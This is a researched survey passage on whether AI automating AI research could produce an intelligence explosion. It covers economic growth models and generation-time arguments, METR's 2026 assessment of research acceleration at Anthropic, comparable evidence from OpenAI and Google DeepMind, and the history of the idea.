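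The second, β, measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and technology becomes four times as good, the same researchers can improve it at only half the previous percentage rate. With a fixed number of people, then, growth always slows. Jones argued that technology had still grown exponentially because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

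AI could supply them much more directly. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and let A now stand for its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The number of researchers is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency:

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

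If the stock of chips stays fixed, everything in front of the last A is constant. This gives the equation at the start of this section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one.

For example, suppose an AI company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms and can therefore run twice as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.6, the larger workforce does 1.52 times as much useful research. If β is 0.4, each further percentage gain takes 1.32 times as much research as before. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and it will rise again after the next doubling. If β were 0.8 instead, the same doubling would cut the growth rate by about 13%.

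Economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β without knowing either value. When a field has advanced at a steady percentage rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, which puts the ratio at about 1, close to the border.

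Their own condition is more demanding, because AI still does only part of the research. They multiply that ratio by how much an AI's capability rises with better algorithms, and by how much the total research effort rises with capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. By their figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point and rising.

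### Too many researchers at once

The derivation treats λ as a constant, which implies that a company with enough researchers could make progress as fast as it liked. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes using today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably several times over.

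Trammell therefore adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets many researchers be useful at the same time. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example, and a simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts at once would be another. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work.

If those means improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

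If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there is no explosion in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, which Eth and Davidson judged likely, the question of whether there would be an explosion stays open until somebody measures how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to repeat one another's work.

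He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI agents can share code and experimental records without years of training, so he thinks replacing human researchers with machines could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also notes that each agent could become smarter, and that developers could make agents think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size, though agents are currently much less varied.

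### Several loops at once

So far the equation has included only one loop, in which software improves software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. For instance, better chips run more AI researchers, which can work on algorithms or on the next chips. Higher output also pays for more research, creating an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

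Feedback loops that would each fade on their own can produce explosive growth together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.6% faster and chips 0.5% faster, and that a 1% improvement in chips makes chips improve 0.6% faster and software 0.5% faster. Software and chips each have an r of 0.6 on their own, so growth in either would slow down if the other stood still. But when both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, and because 1.1% is more than 1%, both growth rates rise. With many sectors, the economists arrange these effects in a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that they use in place of r. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue is above 1.

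*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* has a similar result for AI developers. If they share their improvements, the field can be self-amplifying even when no single developer is.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains the results to a wider audience. It also reports that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold. Hardware research has had much milder diminishing returns than other fields, and automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to an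 explosion as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

The 13% figure is best understood as the threshold for an economy with no bottlenecks, an assumption that Jones and Tonetti reject. Davidson and colleagues in effect set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another in the weak-links formula, to exactly 1. A vast output of automated tasks can then make up for a shortage of human ones without limit.

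Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. But they find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the bottlenecks. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how quickly AI will learn to do the tasks it can't do yet. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

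Bottlenecks inside AI research can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help with some parts of building a model more than others, and that this will produce "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, progress on that process might accelerate for a while. But even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can double in efficiency only once more.

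### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

These models tend to treat accelerating growth and a singularity as the same thing, because in the standard equation any r above 1 produces both. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that the two coincide only because of the equation's form. Economists raise A to a power because it is convenient, and AI progress need not follow that form.

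He replaces A^r with f(A), which can be any function of capability, and asks how long A would take to climb from its starting level to infinity. A small step upwards, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps gives the total:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, capability reaches a singularity at time t*. Otherwise, capability stays finite at all times, even though its growth rate may rise forever.

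Ord's main example is dA/dt = A · log(A). If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A exceeds 500 after one year, 24 million after two, and 10^20 after three. The growth is super-exponential, but A is finite on every date. Ord suggests that a research community could follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they could learn from one another.

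He admits that only a narrow range of functions falls between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a little duplication or rising difficulty could easily push progress out of that range. This correction would be minor on its own, but he makes others.

### The time each round takes

Ord's more important correction is that real AI systems improve in rounds, whereas the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. A company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, the same quantity that mattered so much in Fermi's pile.

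If every round takes equally long, there can be no singularity, however large the gains. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

If A starts at 1 and rises by its own square in each round, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. After five rounds of six months each, the AI would be more than three million times as capable as at the start. A remains finite after every round, so there is no singularity. Under the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity by the end of the first round, when the step-by-step version had only reached 2.

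Ord proves that a singularity has exactly two requirements. The rounds of self-improvement must shorten quickly enough that the lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total, and the gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity.

Two of his examples show that, near the border between reaching a singularity and not reaching one, a small difference in how fast the rounds shorten outweighs any difference in what they achieve. In the first, successive rounds take a half, a third, a quarter as long as the first round, and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2^A, an absurdly large gain. There is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ..., is infinite. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, and the gains are tiny and getting smaller. This one does reach a singularity, after about a century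 if the first round takes a year.

Ord takes a simpler example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. It is the same series that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are speeding up, so each doubling takes half as long as the last:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This works only because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If every doubling took two years, the computers would be only four times as fast after four years.

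The series is Ord's simplification of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The original model has two equations, one for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and one for how much computing power a dollar buys. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing would halve every four years with only humans working on it. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, it would halve every two years, and money spent on AI would buy still more researchers. When the community becomes large, the equations reduce to the standard one with an r of 2.

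The time to reach infinity depends on spending. If people spend enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, it takes less than five years. With a tenth of that money it takes about 11 years, only about two and a half times as long, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22 years.

Solomonoff wrote that such infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he concluded only that the community could probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving in a single year.

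### When rounds can't get any shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own instructions and supporting software in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it good at research, and he expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Finding a better way to train models takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten any of these processes, but each probably has a minimum duration.

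What happens at that minimum depends on the gain per round. If each round adds the same amount of capability, progress becomes a straight line. If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, progress becomes exponential again, only much faster than before. He describes four phases:

1. Human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate keeps rising. Only this phase is super-exponential.
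3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth continues at a high but steady rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase could be extremely fast. If each round made AI 50% more capable, and rounds shortened from a year to a month, capability would go from growing 50% a year to growing about 130-fold a year. Growth at that rate would still be exponential, without a singularity.

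*Recursive Criticality* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can compound, and growing difficulty can later end the self-amplifying period.

Ord also lists several possible ceilings, most of them well below perfect intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. Training data may lack much of the information that people never put into words. An intelligence explosion that reached the limits of neural networks might stop long before producing the perfectly rational and nearly omniscient machine that people sometimes assume would result.

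### What is exploding, and on what scale

In the derivation of r = 1 + λ − β, A stands for efficiency. When A goes to infinity, a company can run an unlimited number of AI researchers on the same chips, but none of them becomes more intelligent in the equations. Ord therefore calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a useful lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent and presumably would if that were the better choice. But he also thinks the economists' model has an important gap, because it does not describe an explosion of intelligence.

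The gap matters most to people who doubt the value of large numbers of copies. If they are right, efficiency could go to infinity without speeding up research much. Even unlimited computing power might not help much with work whose answers no computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms and the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones.

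Economists use efficiency partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on which of two AIs was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. Chess ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale for the odds of winning, so the same progress looks linear in rating points and exponential in the odds.

The same applies to r. Suppose that an AI's capability, A, grows exponentially, which means that r is 1. On a second scale, B, which is the logarithm of A, the same AI improves by a constant amount each year, and r is 0. The AI is at the threshold of an explosion on the first scale but nowhere near it on the second.

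A singularity is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, so the two people would agree about whether and when it happens. Similarly, the 15% in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate depends on the size of a point on their index, but the strength of the whole loop does not. If each point were twice as large, it would add more to research productivity, but a given improvement in algorithms would bring fewer points.

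There are exceptions, because some scales have a maximum. Ord compares two measures of an AI's reliability, the average time it works before making a mistake and the percentage of tasks it gets right. If the AI stopped making mistakes, the first measure would go to infinity and the second would reach 100%. This would not require anything impossible, and the AI might still be unable to do anything harder. Ord calls this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measurement. METR's time horizons could have the same problem.

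### What a few years of data can show

Acceleration over a few years is therefore weaker evidence of a coming singularity than the standard equation suggests. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, a growth rate that keeps rising always leads to a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month, the measure would still be finite at every future date. Whether there is a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A keeps increasing, including at levels of capability that no AI has reached, so growth that looks too slow now could still explode later and accelerating growth could stall. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about f, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

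Noise in the data makes this worse. With the starting values in the first table, capability after three years is 4.0 if r is 0.9 and 5.1 if r is 1.1. Only the second ever reaches infinity, in year 20. To tell them apart, researchers would need a much more exact measure of AI capability than they have. Real data would also reflect changes in staff, chips and money over the same three years.

Ord would still count evidence that r is above 1 over some range in favour of an explosion, and evidence that it is below 1 against one. He would also consider whether r is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. Generation times are much easier to observe than intelligence, and he suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training.

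Ord does not think self-improvement is safe just because a singularity is hard to reach. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the curve of progress would keep its shape and r would not change, but each year would bring a decade's worth of advances at the old pace. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the usual time to react to each advance, unless AI sped up their work as well. A company six months behind the leader would be five years behind at today's pace of research.

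## Evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research

Only data can show how strong the self-improvement loop is, and AI companies hold most of that data. Outsiders got their best look so far in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave METR access to many of its records. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

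### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training chips, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

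METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

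When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace of progress. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a single jump. However, Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

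METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

They ruled out faster growth in training chips, but thought other factors besides AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Their guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher, whom Brinsa cites, told METR that coding a single idea could once take two days, so colleagues skipped some experiments, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI working alone could not yet make major advances in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers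 reported "signs of life".

Progress can also nearly double in speed without a self-improvement loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI agents could do very little research then, so new training methods are the likelier cause. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent acceleration comes on top of that earlier one. But another good idea from human researchers could also have caused the recent acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR had reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, but that Anthropic redacted them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

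### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that a majority of the evidence it found most informative had been removed. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for the dispute about an intelligence explosion, but readers have little means of checking it.

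Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That worry is reasonable if the details are as useful as he suggests, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

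Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment but did not pay for it, although some accounts call it "commissioned". Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its work. It does accept free use of AI companies' models, mostly for data analysis in this case. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR's need for access is probably a bigger problem than the free usage. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

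The assessment also revealed that Anthropic gave METR a more precise estimate than it gave the public. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public description was accurate, but "about two" would have been much more informative.

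Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold.

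### Code, tasks and progress

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September (Infobae, 2026). In the third quarter, its average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The ratings behind that estimate came from Anthropic's own models.

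*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The share of code written by AI, the number of tasks completed and the pace of progress are different quantities. AI can write a very high share of the code while the pace of progress hardly changes. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days: four to write code, one to decide what to test, and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes six days, so the researcher is only about 1.7 times as fast. Progress on the company's models may speed up by less than that, because faster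 researchers may have to wait for the same chips or may test worse ideas.

The volume of code is an even weaker measure, since AI makes it easy to write more than anybody needs. Anthropic said that an eightfold increase in the code its engineers merged was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Completed tasks are better evidence, because somebody wanted them done, but a success rate gives a routine check the same weight as a decisive experiment. Performance on one narrow task can also improve far more than research as a whole. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, though nobody thinks Anthropic's overall progress sped up by nearly that much.

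*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's October finding that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

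In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely, or the situation may have changed within weeks. Both statements could also be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a company might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in its gains without making them any faster.

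### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling a company's progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training chips. If each used to supply half of the progress, and the contribution from chips stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
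2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments that need chips. In a simple model where both matter equally, making the work four times as fast only doubles the output. The speed-up in researchers' work therefore has to be the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the speed-up has to be about 10.

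A speed-up of 10 here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This would help more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because the colleagues would need to coordinate.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and had noted that the company counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as a fourfold speed-up in everything its employees do.

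In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He made this estimate in July and included only the effect of coding agents, so it does not conflict with Cotra's. But it does show that an eightfold increase in code can correspond to a much smaller increase in research productivity.

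Cotra's figure of 10 depends heavily on the second step, so its agreement with the staff's 12 is less reassuring than it looks. If chips matter more than she assumes, or are harder to replace with clever work, the same doubling would require far more from AI.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti also use for tasks. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

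Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total research effort, *F*, as a function of research computing power, *K*, and labour, *L*:

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of computing power. The table shows what happens to research effort if both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then multiplies the labour while the computing power stays the same:

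| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 35 | About 3,200 |

Cotra's second step corresponds to the row for σ = 1. In the row for σ = 0.5, a company could add AI researchers forever and never quite double its research effort. Whitfill and Wu conclude that with σ below 1, better software alone could cause an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They consider that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could have produced an explosion. With σ above 1, the ordinary condition on r applies, and an explosion is at least possible.

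To estimate σ, they collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, so they could look at how the companies changed their mix of chips and people in response.

The first of two models counts computing power directly and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and labor of 2.58. As computing became cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the two inputs look like good substitutes.

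The second model counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which suggests that they had no good alternative. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The model therefore implies that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments.

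Whether a software intelligence explosion looks possible therefore depends on which model is used, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second model, which calculates the number of experiments by dividing research computing by training computing and so always gets the same number. Whitfill and Wu admit that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong". The first model has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did.

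All the data also come from a time when people did nearly all of the research. AI might be better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, in which case it would need fewer large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model leaves out that possibility.

METR's result is some evidence against the strictest version of the limit. If σ were 0.5 with equal weights, more labour alone could never quite double research effort, yet Cotra's first step requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Either labour can replace chips more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic's researchers got many more chips for experiments, or AI helped them waste fewer. A lower weight on computing power would also raise the limit, so this argument rules out very little.

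### Six days with an open question

More AI labour is useful only if the AI can do the work. Most tests of this ability give the AI a score to improve, but much of research has no such score. Peer review is an unreliable substitute. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

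In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question. Salvaggio relied on this study for his doubts about AI's research judgement, and Narayanan is one of its authors.

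They used two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other on a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and web access.

The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and repaired crashing machines. This was a surprise, because nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the human authors rejected both papers outright, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

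The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the human authors', but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

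They also asked AI reviewers for comments, and got many of the same criticisms that the human graders made later. They mostly responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts, much as they now do with answers that a program can check. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers were that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

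The evidence comes from only five runs, two of which were pilots. In one of the others, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempted one of the questions with different software and failed in nearly all the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released stronger models since. In October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) described an agent that chose its own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had compared those reviewers' ratings with human decisions.

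These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much is raising a known score. If most of it is raising known scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed up a company a great deal while people choose the research questions.

### A loop or an explosion

Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as its old pace. The three main views make different predictions about what multiple METR would find if it repeated its assessment every six months.

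| View | Prediction for the multiple | Results in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | It keeps rising, even without faster growth in chips or staff | Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck |
| Gradual speed-up | It rises over years and stays far below the speed-up on single tasks | Staff report a speed-up of 12, but progress is only twice as fast; agents can do the engineering but lack judgement |
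| Fading gains | It levels off or falls, or holds only with more and more AI labour | Google DeepMind's index rose steadily, and Whitfill and Wu's second model has chips holding research back |

The METR estimate moved several forecasters towards the first view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now think that, unless someone deliberately slows development, an AI will probably be built in 2027 that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

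The forecasters' surprise is good evidence that their old model was wrong, but much weaker evidence about what will happen next. Some of their new forecasts extend recent trends in a straight line, and one relies on employees' reports of their own productivity. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

If the multiple stayed at 2, there would be a feedback loop but no intelligence explosion. The evidence for the loop itself is now fairly strong. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, an increase in training chips doesn't explain it, and researchers can describe experiments they run only because AI made them easy to run. The weakest part of the evidence is the 80% share, which is a guess.

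The evidence for an explosion is much weaker. No company has held its chips and staff constant to test whether its progress still accelerates. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing two periods, so it can show that progress became faster but not that the acceleration is growing. Lifland and colleagues tried adding a second point to their model, an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months would be the right kind of evidence, but both numbers depend on judgement, and a single rise could also come from a one-time improvement in coding agents.

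The benchmarks also don't cover everything that an intelligence explosion would need. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are approaching full marks on many of the benchmarks, so the index may become less able to detect further acceleration.

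## How news reports, politicians and surveys use the terms

Data on AI research can help show whether a feedback loop is becoming an intelligence explosion, but few people see them. Most people come across the idea in a news story, and lawmakers have started to write it into bills. The terms have as many meanings in news stories and bills as they do among researchers, and a headline has no room to explain which one the writer means.

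### The *Life* article of 1970

An early popular version of the idea appeared in Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine profile of Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and then start to educate itself. "In a few months it will be at genius level", the quotation continued, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable".

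Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser, who collected the evidence, found that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

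Minsky may still have said it, but the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. His later account is also weak evidence. He recalled sharing the view that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981.

The quotation, whoever wrote it, describes a different process from Good's. Its machine learns very quickly, like the one in Turing's 1951 talk, but doesn't design anything. A fast learner may still be limited by its own design. The quotation gives a timetable for the machine's progress after it arrives, but no reason why its learning should keep getting faster.

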